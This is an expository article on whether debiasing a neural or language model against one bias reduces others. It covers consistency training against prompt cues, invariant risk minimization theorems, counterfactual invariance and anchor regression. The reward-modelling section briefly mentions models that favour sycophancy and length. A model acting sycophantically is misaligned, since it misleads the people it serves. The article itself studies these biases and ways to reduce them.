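# When Removing One Bias from a Neural Model Removes Others: Theory and Evidence

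## What counts as a bias, as debiasing and as transfer

Debiasing a neural network means changing the network, its training data or its inputs so that it relies less on information that ought not to affect its output. Developers can do this only for biases they have thought of, but a model in use is exposed to others too, so it matters in practice whether correcting one bias also weakens another. Theorists have proved results about when a model ignores irrelevant features, mostly for linear models and image classifiers. Experimenters have corrected one bias in language models and then measured others. Extending the theorems to these language models is mostly conjecture.

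In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 on questions to which they had added a remark such as "I think the answer is B", with the suggested option chosen at random. They trained the model to reproduce the reasoning and answer it had given to the same question without the remark, so the method needed no correct answers. They then tested it on a different kind of misleading prompt, which presented the test question as a solved example with a wrong answer and then asked the question again. Before training, the mislabelled example raised the rate at which the model chose that wrong answer by 36 percentage points. After training, it raised the rate by 10 points, although the training had used only user suggestions.

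This may happen because both texts point to an option without giving evidence for it, and the training taught the model to discount such pointing in general. Further training in itself explains part of the improvement, since a control model trained on its own answers, with no suggestions in the prompts, also improved, from 36 points to 28. The effect is also not dependable. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested a version of the same training on two smaller models that answered with a bare letter. It found no clear reduction for mislabelled examples, and one other kind of misleading text gained influence.

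### Three senses of "bias"

Much research on language models uses "bias" for a systematic error with no social content. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) separates this sense from social bias in a footnote, and defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. A well-known example comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, pairs of sentences that share many words tend to be labelled "entailment". A model can use this regularity, a dataset shortcut, to score well by counting shared words, but it will then wrongly judge that "the dog bit the man" entails "the man bit the dog".

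A prompt cue is text in the prompt that points to an answer without giving evidence for it. The user's "I think the answer is B" and the mislabelled example are both prompt cues. The line between prompt cues and dataset shortcuts is blurry. Chua and colleagues also tested a cue in which a black square marks the right option in every solved example and a wrong option in the final question. In effect, this puts a tiny dataset with a shortcut inside the prompt.

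Social bias is a model's unequal or stereotyped treatment of groups such as genders, races or religions. StereoSet, a widely used test, presents sentences with a gap, such as "our housekeeper is ...", and records whether the model assigns a higher probability to "Mexican" than to "American".

A theorem about one kind of bias may not hold for another, because the assumptions differ. Results on dataset shortcuts usually assume that every input has a true label and that the shortcut's relationship to the label can change between data sources. For a prompt cue, researchers can often compare the same question with and without the cue. Some biases don't allow this comparison. As Chua and colleagues note, a list of answer options always has an order, so their method cannot target a preference for the first option. Cues are also sometimes right, since a user who suggests an answer may know it, and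 a proof that treats the cue as pure noise does not apply in that case.

Social bias is even further from the theorists' setting. Nothing in the sentence settles the housekeeper's nationality, so there is no true label. In other cases there is a correct answer, and reaching it requires telling groups apart. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of the compulsory military draft in the United States, which applies to men and not to women. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward treating all groups alike. A model that ignored gender would do well on those 32 but get the draft wrong. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. If that is right, equal treatment can itself be a shortcut.

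### Core features and shortcuts

In the standard example of a shortcut, most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so a classifier trained on them may learn the colour of the ground and call a cow on a beach a camel. The animal's shape is the core feature, the part of the input that should determine the answer. The background is the shortcut, or spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but may not do so in use. Bell and Wang (2024) explain in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have limited control over which of them training finds.

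We can write an input as a core feature c and a shortcut s, and the model as a function f(c, s). The model is invariant to the shortcut if f(c, s) = f(c, s′) for every c and every pair of values s and s′. In the example, this means that swapping grass for sand never changes the answer. The input may also contain a second shortcut t, such as a photographer's watermark that appears mostly on camel pictures. Invariance to the background then requires f(c, s, t) = f(c, s′, t), and a model that uses only the watermark satisfies this. So, by definition, invariance to one shortcut does not imply invariance to the other. If debiasing against the background also weakens the model's reliance on the watermark, the reason must be how the model represents the two features or how the training changed it.

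Which features count as core is partly a human choice. In statistics a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, but Bell and Wang found that very few of the machine-learning papers they reviewed relied on formal causal definitions. Researchers objected to a correlation on one of four other grounds: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a person would not use it, or it does harm. A correlation can be spurious by one definition and not by another. For example, tidal range predicts how bright the night is because both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but the correlation is stable and a forecaster could use it. People may disagree about which features are shortcuts, so somebody has to specify which ones a method should remove.

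### The families of debiasing

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, 2023) groups debiasing methods by the stage at which they intervene: on the data before training, during training, while the model runs, or on its finished output. For transfer, the information a method needs about the bias in advance matters at least as much as the stage.

Reweighting and rebalancing leave the examples unchanged but adjust how much each one counts, so that the few examples of cows on sand count as much in total as the many on grass. Distributionally robust optimisation, a related method, trains for the least favourable mixture of the data instead of the average; *RobustDebias* (2026) applies it to language models. Other methods edit the inputs. They replace "he" with "she" in "the doctor went to the room and he grabbed the syringe", or "church" with "mosque", and train on both versions.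 A third approach adds a penalty to the training objective that grows as the model's output or internal state depends more on an attribute such as gender.

Consistency training pushes a model to respond similarly to related versions of an input, without needing the correct response. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues applied to GPT-3.5, does this for the written answer. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a variant that does this for the activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer.

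Other methods edit the model's internal representation directly. One trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the representation, deletes the directions the classifier used, and repeats. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compared this procedure with four others. Finally, prompting leaves the model unchanged and adds an instruction or a request to reconsider. Its effects vary by group. In a test in *Bias after Prompting* (2025), asking a Llama model to revise its answers reduced bias for nationality and physical appearance but increased it for sexual orientation.

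Nearly all of these methods need a specified target. Swapping words requires a list of words, and BCT requires the text of a cue. Any benefit beyond that target has to come from transfer.

### Defining and measuring transfer

Suppose developers debias a model against bias A and then test it on bias B, which played no part in the debiasing. B is called a held-out bias, and transfer is the change in B caused by debiasing against A. Transfer is positive if B shrinks and negative if B grows. Researchers who study social bias call it spillover when B concerns an untargeted group attribute. Both positive and negative transfer occur. In *Debias It Yourself* (2026), training on gender reduced bias along other social dimensions. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a critic model trained on four biases of AI judges lowered performance in five of nine tests on new biases.

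For prompt cues the usual yardstick is the biased reasoning rate, or BRR. Take a question and a particular wrong answer w. Then

BRR = P(model answers w, given a cue pointing to w) − P(model answers w, given no cue)

BRR ratio = BRR after training ÷ BRR before training

A ratio of 1 means no change, 0 means that the bias is gone, and anything above 1 means that it grew.

Suppose a model picks the wrong answer w on 12% of questions without a cue and on 52% when a mislabelled example points to w, so its BRR is 40%. After consistency training on users' suggestions, the two rates are 12% and 36%, so the BRR is 24% and the ratio is 24/40 = 0.60. A control copy, fine-tuned on the same questions and answers without any suggestions, ends with a BRR of 36%, a ratio of 0.90. The BRR fell by 40% in the debiased model and by 10% in the control, so only the difference, 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, is due to the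 debiasing. By the same arithmetic, 8 of the 26 points that GPT-3.5 gained on mislabelled examples came with further training of any kind, and 18 with training on the cue.

Chua and colleagues use the original model's uncued rate as the baseline throughout, subtracting it even from the trained model's cued rate. If training changes how a model answers ordinary questions, their BRR includes that change as if it were a change in the response to the cue.

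Other biases are measured differently. For dataset shortcuts, researchers often report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group of inputs it handles worst. Inputs are grouped by which shortcuts disagree with the label, as when a cow appears on sand. For stereotypes, researchers count how often the model prefers the stereotyped sentence. Transfer is defined the same way in each case, but a ratio of 0.60 on one scale cannot be converted into a gain of some number of points on another.

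### New biases, new tasks, new wordings and new languages

A "held-out" test can use the trained cue on a new task, the trained cue in new words, or a new kind of cue, and researchers do not always specify which. Only the last tests transfer in the sense used here. Gupta and colleagues traced one apparent conflict between results to this ambiguity. Gautam and colleagues (2026) had reported almost no remaining bias on held-out data for two consistency methods that work on a Llama model's internals, but the held-out items were new questions with the same cue wording as in training. When Gupta and colleagues trained the same model with the same methods and tested five new kinds of cue, the share of correct answers that a wrong cue could overturn fell only from 42% to about 34%.

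Studies may also change both the bias and the task at once, as Chua and colleagues did. Success is then stronger evidence of transfer, but failure is harder to interpret. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) also changed both, testing on unseen kinds of program and unseen attributes such as religion, and the share of biased programs fell from 60.0% to 54.4%. The variety of wording used in training matters too. When Chua and colleagues trained on 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, the average ratio on held-out biases was 0.63, compared with 0.80 when they used a single phrasing. Yet the resulting model was no more consistent when they rephrased the questions themselves, so its resistance to the cue did not extend to irrelevant changes in general.

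A debiasing method may not work in a new language, which would make it impossible to test transfer there. Meade and colleagues point out that many techniques for gender bias do not carry over to languages with grammatical gender, such as French, where changing one pronoun can require changes throughout the sentence.

### What can imitate transfer

The control copy shows how much of an apparent debiasing effect comes from fine-tuning in general, an amount that is hard to predict. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, training a Gemma model on its own answers to prompts without cues produced two thirds of BCT's improvement on the trained cue. The same control made a Llama model follow cues more, so the control result from either model would have been misleading for the other.

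A model can also lose a bias by losing an ability. If it no longer uses solved examples in a prompt, a mislabelled one cannot sway it. Meade and colleagues found that one technique cut the gender stereotype score of GPT-2, an early language model, from 62.7% to 56.1%, but more than doubled its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 30 to 65. *BiasEdit* (2025) therefore says an ideal method should leave a model's language modelling score unchanged. For prompt cues, the equivalent check is accuracy on questions without cues. Chua and colleagues measured 61.5% after BCT, 61.1% for the control and 62.9% for the original. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) reports the same check across held-out bias types, but its questions were so hard that accuracy stayed at or below about 25%, so a loss would be difficult to detect. Accuracy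 without cues also doesn't show whether a model makes less use of correct cues. Gupta and colleagues found that cues naming the correct answer lost about as much influence as wrong ones, and a test with only wrong cues would miss that loss and show only the improvement.

Some metrics improve when answers become random. StereoSet's ideal score is 50%, meaning that the model chooses the stereotype half the time, and a model choosing at random achieves it. The BRR has the same weakness when each model supplies its own uncued baseline. A model that guesses among four options picks w a quarter of the time with or without the cue, so its BRR is zero. A model that always answers D also scores zero. Gemma came close to this under rate-matching training, which rewards a model for naming the cued option equally often with and without the cue. It came to answer D on 54% of uncued questions and looked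 unusually resistant to new cues. When Gupta and colleagues compared it with the original model given roughly the same lean towards D, most of the method's lead over BCT on held-out cues disappeared.

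## Invariance learning and how many environments it needs

A model can ignore one shortcut and still rely on another, so a theory of transfer has to explain what would make it stop using both. The most developed candidate is invariance learning, which trains a model to use only features whose relation to the label stays the same across data sources. If this worked in general, it would remove even shortcuts that nobody had listed. Theorists have identified conditions under which it works, mostly for linear models, but those conditions are hard to meet.

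### Invariance to a named attribute

Developers often test a model by changing something irrelevant in the input, such as a name, and checking whether the output changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this test into a definition. Let Z be an attribute that ought not to affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the text that would have resulted if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, for almost every text,

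f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

This resembles the condition f(c, s) = f(c, s′), but a change in Z may alter several parts of the text at once. A reviewer who liked the shoes more would have used warmer adjectives and might also have written a longer review.

Veitch and colleagues derived conditions that a counterfactually invariant predictor must meet in observed data, because nobody can observe the review that the same person would have written in a different mood. The conditions depend on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

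Suppose a model predicts whether readers will vote a product review helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment. The text causes the label, because readers vote after reading. Sentiment and votes may still share a hidden cause, for instance if people who review books are more upbeat and book buyers vote more generously. The parts of the text that sentiment does not affect are then independent of sentiment, so if a predictor uses only those parts, its output is independent of Z.

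Now suppose the task is to predict the star rating that accompanies a film review, and Z is the film's genre. The label causes the text, because reviewers write to explain their rating. If fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings, any accurate prediction of the rating will correlate with genre, even if the predictor ignores every mention of genre. The output should therefore be independent of genre only among reviews with the same rating.

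Each condition yields a penalty that developers can add to the training objective. Write D for a distance between two distributions of the model's output. With two values of Z and two labels, the penalties are

text causes label: D( f(X) given Z = 0, f(X) given Z = 1 )

label causes text: the sum, over both labels y, of D( f(X) given Z = 0 and Y = y, f(X) given Z = 1 and Y = y )

The version that compares texts with the same label is also right when the text causes the label but Z and the label are linked only through which examples entered the dataset. When Z is a protected attribute such as gender, fairness researchers call this version equalised odds and the one that ignores the label demographic parity.

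Using the wrong penalty can do harm. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on product reviews in which the product category shapes the text, then tested it by swapping positive and negative adjectives. The mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to the swap than using no penalty. In natural language inference, where annotators write the second sentence to fit a label, the matching penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and the mismatched one did not help. Choosing the cue at random avoids the problem. Chua and colleagues picked the user's suggested option at random, which made the cue independent of the correct answer, so an invariant model meets both conditions.

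A model can meet the right independence condition and still not be invariant. Suppose a classifier accepts half the applications written by men and half of those written by women. It is perfectly invariant if changing the applicant's gender would never change a decision. But the acceptance rates would be the same if every decision would flip, with half the applications succeeding only from a man and the other half only from a woman. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, generalise this example by proving that no set of independence conditions bounds how often a yes-or-no output would stay the same if Z changed. They also prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only counterfactually invariant functions are those that use nothing Z affects. If gender affects every variable in an application, only a constant output is invariant.

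This problem mostly doesn't arise with prompt cues, because researchers can observe both versions of a question. For social attributes, swapping words only approximates the text a different person would have written.

Veitch and colleagues also prove that, under conditions on the causal structure, the best counterfactually invariant predictor on the training data remains the best one when the link between Z and the label changes. This guarantee covers only the named attribute Z, so it can't be used to predict whether debiasing transfers to a second attribute.

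### Learning from environments instead of names

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method, IRM, that needs no named attribute. It requires only that the training data come from separate environments, meaning sources or conditions across which the core feature relates to the label in the same way but shortcuts may not. In the paper's example, 80% of the cows in photographs from one country stand on grass, compared with 90% in another.

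A small linear example shows what the method exploits. A core feature x₁ causes the label y, and y in turn causes a shortcut x₂:

x₁ = noise with variance σ²

y = x₁ + noise with variance σ²

x₂ = y + noise with variance 1

The environments differ in σ². The best linear prediction of y from both features gives x₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 when σ² is 10, 0.95 when it is 20, and 0.50 when it is 1. A model trained on pooled data with σ² at 10 and 20 therefore relies heavily on x₂ and predicts poorly when σ² is 1. The best linear prediction from x₁ alone gives x₁ a weight of 1 in every environment.

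IRM splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. With Rᵉ for the average error in environment e, the objective is

minimise the sum over environments of Rᵉ(w∘Φ), choosing Φ and w

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower Rᵉ than w

The problem has two levels because the constraint contains another minimisation. If Φ kept x₂, the best classifier would be different in each environment, so no single w could satisfy the constraint.

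Solving this exactly is impractical for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fixed the classifier at the number 1 and replaced the constraint with a penalty:

minimise the sum over environments of Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖gradient of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1‖²

The gradient measures whether scaling all the model's outputs slightly up or down would reduce the error in that environment. A model that relies on grass and matches its confidence to the average of 85% is overconfident in the country where 80% of cows stand on grass and underconfident in the country where 90% do. Rescaling would reduce the error in both countries, so the penalty is positive. The number λ sets the penalty's weight relative to accuracy.

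### How many environments are enough

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for the linear case. They assume that the label is a linear function of hidden core features plus independent noise. They also assume that the input is a linear mixture of core features and shortcuts, and that a linear map can recover the core features from it. Suppose the input has d dimensions and Φ keeps r of them. If there are more than d − r + d/r training environments, and they differ enough that none is redundant, then a linear predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all possible ones. For example, if a small language model represents a text with 768 numbers and Φ keeps 10 dimensions, the theorem requires 835 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a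 version for nonlinear models.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a lower threshold and showed what happens below it. In their model the label is +1 or −1. The core features follow a normal distribution whose mean depends on the label in the same way in every environment. The shortcuts also follow a normal distribution, but its mean and variance change with the environment. The input is a linear mixture of the two kinds of feature, and the learner has unlimited data and knows which environment each example came from. If the number of environments, E, is greater than the number of shortcut dimensions, dₛ, then, barring degenerate cases, every non-constant linear predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint uses only core features. If E is at most dₛ and the shortcuts' means are linearly independent, some predictor that uses shortcuts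 also satisfies the constraint, and it has a lower training error than the best predictor that uses only core features, so minimising the error leads away from the invariant predictor.

The proof works by counting equations. Suppose there are two shortcuts, the grass and a photographer's watermark, with noise of equal and constant size. A shortcut's strength is its average value on pictures of cows, and its average on pictures of camels is the negative of that. In one country the grass has strength 3 and the watermark 1, and in another the grass has strength 1 and the watermark 2. Each shortcut's strength differs between the countries, so IRM would reject either one alone. But the blend 0.2 × grass + 0.4 × watermark has strength 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 in the first country and 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 in the second. The best weight for the blend is the same in both, so IRM would accept it as a stable feature.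 In a third country, where the grass has strength 2 and the watermark −2, the blend has strength −0.4 and points to the wrong animal.

Each environment adds one equation that a blend must satisfy, and a blend of dₛ shortcuts has dₛ adjustable weights. If there are no more equations than weights, a solution exists. With more than dₛ environments, the only solution is generally to give the shortcuts zero weight. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the failure can be extreme, because a predictor that uses only shortcuts can satisfy the constraint and beat the invariant predictor in every training environment where the blend is strong enough.

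The threshold is based on the number of independent dimensions along which shortcuts vary, which may differ from the number of named biases. Ten wordings of a user's suggestion might vary along a single dimension, while "stereotyping" might involve hundreds.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only core features on inputs close to the training environments and, like an ordinary model, uses shortcuts everywhere else. The penalty is almost zero because nearly all the training data fall in the region where the predictor uses only core features. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, nearly all the inputs fall outside that region, and accuracy can drop close to zero if the shortcuts have reversed there. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores well on the training objective, but not that training a neural network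 would produce it.

### A failure that more environments do not cure

The practical penalty can fail even when the environments are sufficient. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, studied a problem in which the label and two features each equal +1 or −1. The core feature disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. The shortcut disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. They proved that any two such environments identify the invariant predictors exactly. The only invariant predictors are one that uses just the core feature and one that always outputs zero. Full IRM returns the one that uses the core feature, but the practical version, with its penalty at full strength, returns a different predictor.

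| Method | Output when both features are +1 | Output when only the core feature is +1 | Loss, shortcut wrong 20% of the time | Loss, shortcut wrong 25% | Loss, shortcut wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Flipping the shortcut moves the output of practical IRM by about 0.66, compared with 0.49 after ordinary training, so practical IRM increases the model's reliance on the shortcut. This happens because the penalty checks only whether rescaling all the outputs by a common factor would help in each environment. When the two features agree, the best output is 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other, so the model's output of 0.96 is too confident. When they disagree, the best outputs are 0.38 and 0.50, so the model's output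 of 0.29 is too cautious. The two errors cancel, so no overall rescaling helps and the penalty is zero. Full IRM would detect both errors because it allows a separate correction for each output. Adding any number of environments in which the shortcut is wrong less than 28% of the time does not change the result.

When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured images of digits with the same statistics, practical IRM and ordinary training performed about equally badly. They also point out that nobody has a principled way to choose λ. Arjovsky and colleagues chose their settings partly by performance on the test environment, which developers cannot do for a bias they have not yet encountered.

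### The same data can fit different shortcuts

Without environment labels, no method can reliably tell a core feature from a shortcut. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which feature x₁ agrees with the label on 75% of the training examples and feature x₂ agrees with it on 85%. Two different processes might have produced this data. In the first, x₁ causes the label with 75% reliability everywhere, and the label produces x₂ with 80% reliability in one environment and 90% in another. In the second, x₂ causes the label with 85% reliability everywhere, and the label produces x₁ with 80% reliability in one environment and 70% in another. If the environments are mixed in equal parts, both processes give every combination of x₁, x₂ and label the same probability. A learner with only the mixture will therefore treat the two cases alike and fail in at least one.

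Lin and colleagues proved that such a rival process exists for any data of this general kind, and they tested the consequences on two datasets of coloured digits. The digit's shape was the stable feature in one dataset, and its colour was in the other. EIIL, a method that infers the environments from the errors of a first model, has a built-in bias toward shape. Its accuracy in a new environment was 67.2% when shape was stable but 17.8% when colour was. IRM, which had the true environment labels, reached 66.4% and 84.7% respectively.

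The labels helped because the shortcut varied between the environments. They would not help with a watermark that appears on 85% of camel pictures in every training country, because the data are equally consistent with the watermark staying reliable and with it disappearing next year. A held-out bias is usually in this position, because the debiasing data did not vary it. Any prediction that it will shrink therefore needs an assumption from outside the data, such as that the model represents the held-out bias and the trained one in the same way, or, as in anchor regression, that new shifts are in directions already seen in the training data.

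Even when shortcuts vary across environments, invariance learning must assume that no environment changes how the label arises from its causes. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) calls this assumption modularity. Language data can easily violate it. If two groups of annotators apply different standards for toxicity, the relation between the core features and the label differs between the groups, and IRM may discard features it should use. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) proved in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* that invariance alone cannot identify causal variables hidden inside raw inputs.

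### Treating biases as random draws

The theorems so far concern every possible environment, including very unlikely ones. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, set a weaker goal. They assume that the environments in training and in use are all draws from one distribution, as a set of hospitals might be. A model's error in a randomly drawn environment is then a random quantity, and they look for the model with the smallest t such that

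P(error in a new environment ≤ t) ≥ α

Setting α to 0.5 minimises the median error, and setting it to 1 gives the worst case again. They estimated t by fitting a smooth curve to the errors in the training environments, which extends somewhat beyond the largest error observed. They proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of environments and examples per environment grow, but a tight guarantee needs many environments.

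The same idea can be applied to biases. Suppose researchers test a fixed model on n held-out biases, and the next bias it meets is exchangeable with them, which means that any ordering of the n + 1 biases is equally likely. Each of them then has the same chance of being the worst. Ignoring ties,

P(the next bias is worse than all n tested) = 1/(n + 1)

After eight held-out tests, the number of cues in the study by Chua and colleagues, this probability is 1/9, or about 11%. Reducing it to 5% takes 19 tests, and reducing it to 1% takes 99. The calculation requires no theory of how the model works, but it does not show how much worse the next bias might be. The 1/9 is also an average over all the sets of nine biases that might have come up, so it stays the same even if the eight results are very good or very bad.

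Real biases are not exchangeable. Researchers test the ones they have thought of and can easily build, which are often variants of biases in earlier papers. The next bias may come from a kind of input that did not exist when they designed the tests, or from someone who searched for whatever still sways the model. And if developers used the eight results to choose between training methods, the model is fitted to those eight but not to the ninth. All of these make the next bias more likely to be the worst, so 1/9 is better read as an optimistic figure than a safe upper limit. Exchangeability is more believable for hospitals, because a researcher can list them and sample at random, which nobody can do for biases.

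### Tests on language models

Invariance learning has a mixed record on text. Lopez-Paz (2026), who helped invent IRM, concedes in *Against All Likelihood* that there was limited evidence that it outperformed ordinary training. He treats the lack of a recipe for choosing environments as a central obstacle. He also sketches a way to test at inference time whether a language model's statements stay the same when their context changes, but reports no experiment.

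The most direct recent test is more favourable to IRM. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of DistilBERT, a small language model, fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its 768-number representation of each text. They added an artificial shortcut to three datasets, such as an inserted word that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The label produced the shortcut in some versions, a hidden common cause linked the two in others, and the selection of examples linked them in the rest. When the shortcut was reversed at test time, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut type, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, IRM scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ordinary training because it had given up a feature that was still useful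 there.

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a social bias in short biographies labelled by profession. Gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% of the biographies in one training environment and 80% in the other, and the researchers reversed the association for the test. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43% with ordinary training to 79% with IRM. Results were weaker when the shortcut already had a meaning for the model. In film reviews with inserted actors' names, a misleading name lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy by 18.6 points. A moderate IRM penalty reduced the loss to 14.6 points, and a strong one reduced it to 4.9 points but lowered accuracy on unmodified reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. The 4.9-point figure is partly an artefact, because the effects on positive and negative reviews partly cancelled out.

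Two environments were enough here, far fewer than the 835 in the earlier calculation. Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold suggests this may be because the experimenters varied a single shortcut, so there may have been only about one dimension to eliminate. Earlier studies that Grunenwald and colleagues review fit this reading. Environments built to differ in a known bias worked better than natural genres of text, which brought little benefit. But in all of these experiments with built environments, researchers tested the shortcut they had varied in training, so they measured robustness to a trained bias rather than transfer to other biases.

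Most work on chat models again targets named attributes. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies independence penalties like those of Veitch and colleagues to reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training, and tests them on sycophancy, answer length, misleading concepts and discrimination. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates a reward model's representation into causal and non-causal parts and reports that the scores depend less on length and sycophancy. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in demographic information. It equalises the expected reward across the two prompts in a pair during reinforcement learning, and labels each pair by whether the information changes what a correct answer requires. These labels specify where invariance is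 wanted, a human judgement that the theorems assume has already been made.

### Predictions for language models

No theorem here covers a fully trained language model, so applying the results to one is conjecture. But the results suggest patterns that experiments could confirm or rule out.

Variety in the debiasing data should matter more than quantity, because a new kind of cue may add an environment, while more questions with the same cue do not. Chua and colleagues got an extra benefit from training on many paraphrases, which suggests the same, although paraphrases are a mild form of variety.

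Transfer should also depend on whether the trained and held-out biases share a dimension. If a user's suggestion and a mislabelled example both affect GPT-3.5 through the same internal signal that something points to option B, training against either could remove both biases, which would explain the transfer that Chua and colleagues measured. If they act through separate signals, the theory gives no reason to expect more transfer than further training of any kind produces.

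If language models behave like the switching predictor of Rosenfeld and colleagues, a debiased model will resist cues similar to the trained ones but respond to distant ones as it did before debiasing. Success on reworded versions of the trained cue would then be poor evidence of how the model handles new kinds of cue. The small drop that Gupta and colleagues measured on new kinds of cue fits this account, but a model with only a weak shared signal would produce the same result. Testing one model on cues increasingly distant from the training cue would help separate the two explanations. A switching predictor would return sharply to its old behaviour, while a weak shared signal would give a small benefit at every distance.

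## Robustness to shifts seen and not seen in training

IRM is meant to produce a predictor that works in every possible environment, which may be more than developers need. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019) proved a more modest guarantee for linear models. It covers a precisely specified set of new shifts, which resemble those in the training data but may be larger. This sharpens the idea that transfer depends on a shared dimension. Robustness to one bias should extend to another to the extent that both move the model's features in the same direction.

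### Anchor regression

The method needs an observed source of variation that nothing else in the system influences. This source is the anchor, A, and it might record which hospital, year or laboratory batch an observation came from. The task is to predict Y from features X when a hidden variable H may affect both. All the relationships are linear:

(X, Y, H) = B · (X, Y, H) + noise + M · A

The matrix B holds the effects of the variables on each other, and M holds the effects of the anchor on them. The anchor may act on the features, the label, the hidden variable or all three.

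A predictor multiplies the features by weights b, so its error is Y − b·X. Write P(error) for the part of the error that A predicts. The objective is

minimise over b: E[(error − P(error))²] + γ · E[(P(error))²]

If A labels separate environments, P(error) is the mean error in each one. The first term measures how much errors vary within environments, and the second penalises predictions that are systematically too high or too low in some of them. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary least squares, and a larger γ puts more weight on removing differences between environments.

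The theorem concerns a new environment in which some shift v replaces M · A. It holds for any weights b:

objective = the largest expected squared error over all shifts v in C(γ)

C(γ) = all v such that v vᵀ ⪯ γ · M E[A Aᵀ] Mᵀ

The symbol ⪯ means that, along every direction, the squared component of v is at most γ times the average squared component of the training shifts. If the training shifts had no component along some direction, the limit there is zero for any γ. Raising γ therefore covers larger shifts but no new directions.

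In a companion result, *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) shows that a predictor's errors have the same distribution under every shift of the form M · δ, however large, exactly when the errors are uncorrelated with the anchor. Bühlmann also discusses choosing γ based on how much disturbance developers expect, or by holding out whole environments and finding which value gives the best predictions for them. If all the variables are normally distributed, γ also corresponds to a quantile of the error across anchor values, and aiming for the 95th percentile gives a γ of 3.84. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) uses intensive-care datasets as environments, so the guarantee there concerns new units that differ in the same ways as the training units, but more strongly.

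### Protection in one direction and its price in another

One of Rothenhäusler and colleagues' examples becomes easier to follow with names attached. Suppose a model predicts earnings from schooling, and nobody has recorded family wealth, which raises both. The anchor is one of two regions, coded +1 and −1, that differ in how much schooling they provide:

schooling = region + wealth + noise

earnings = schooling + 2 × wealth + noise

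Wealth and both noise terms have variance 1. The true effect of schooling is 1, but least squares estimates it as 1.67 because schooling is also a proxy for wealth. The table gives the mean squared errors implied by these equations for four values of γ. In each new environment, the stated shift replaces the effect of region.

| γ | Weight on schooling | No shift | Schooling shifts by 1.8 | Schooling shifts by 5 | Wealth shifts by 1.8 |
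|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 28.0 | 6.2 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 13.5 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 18.0 |

With γ = 5, the guarantee covers shifts in schooling up to √5, or about 2.2. This setting has the lowest error of the four when the shift is 1.8. The true causal weight of 1 has lower error than γ = 5 only when the shift exceeds about 3.5, and it has the highest error when nothing shifts.

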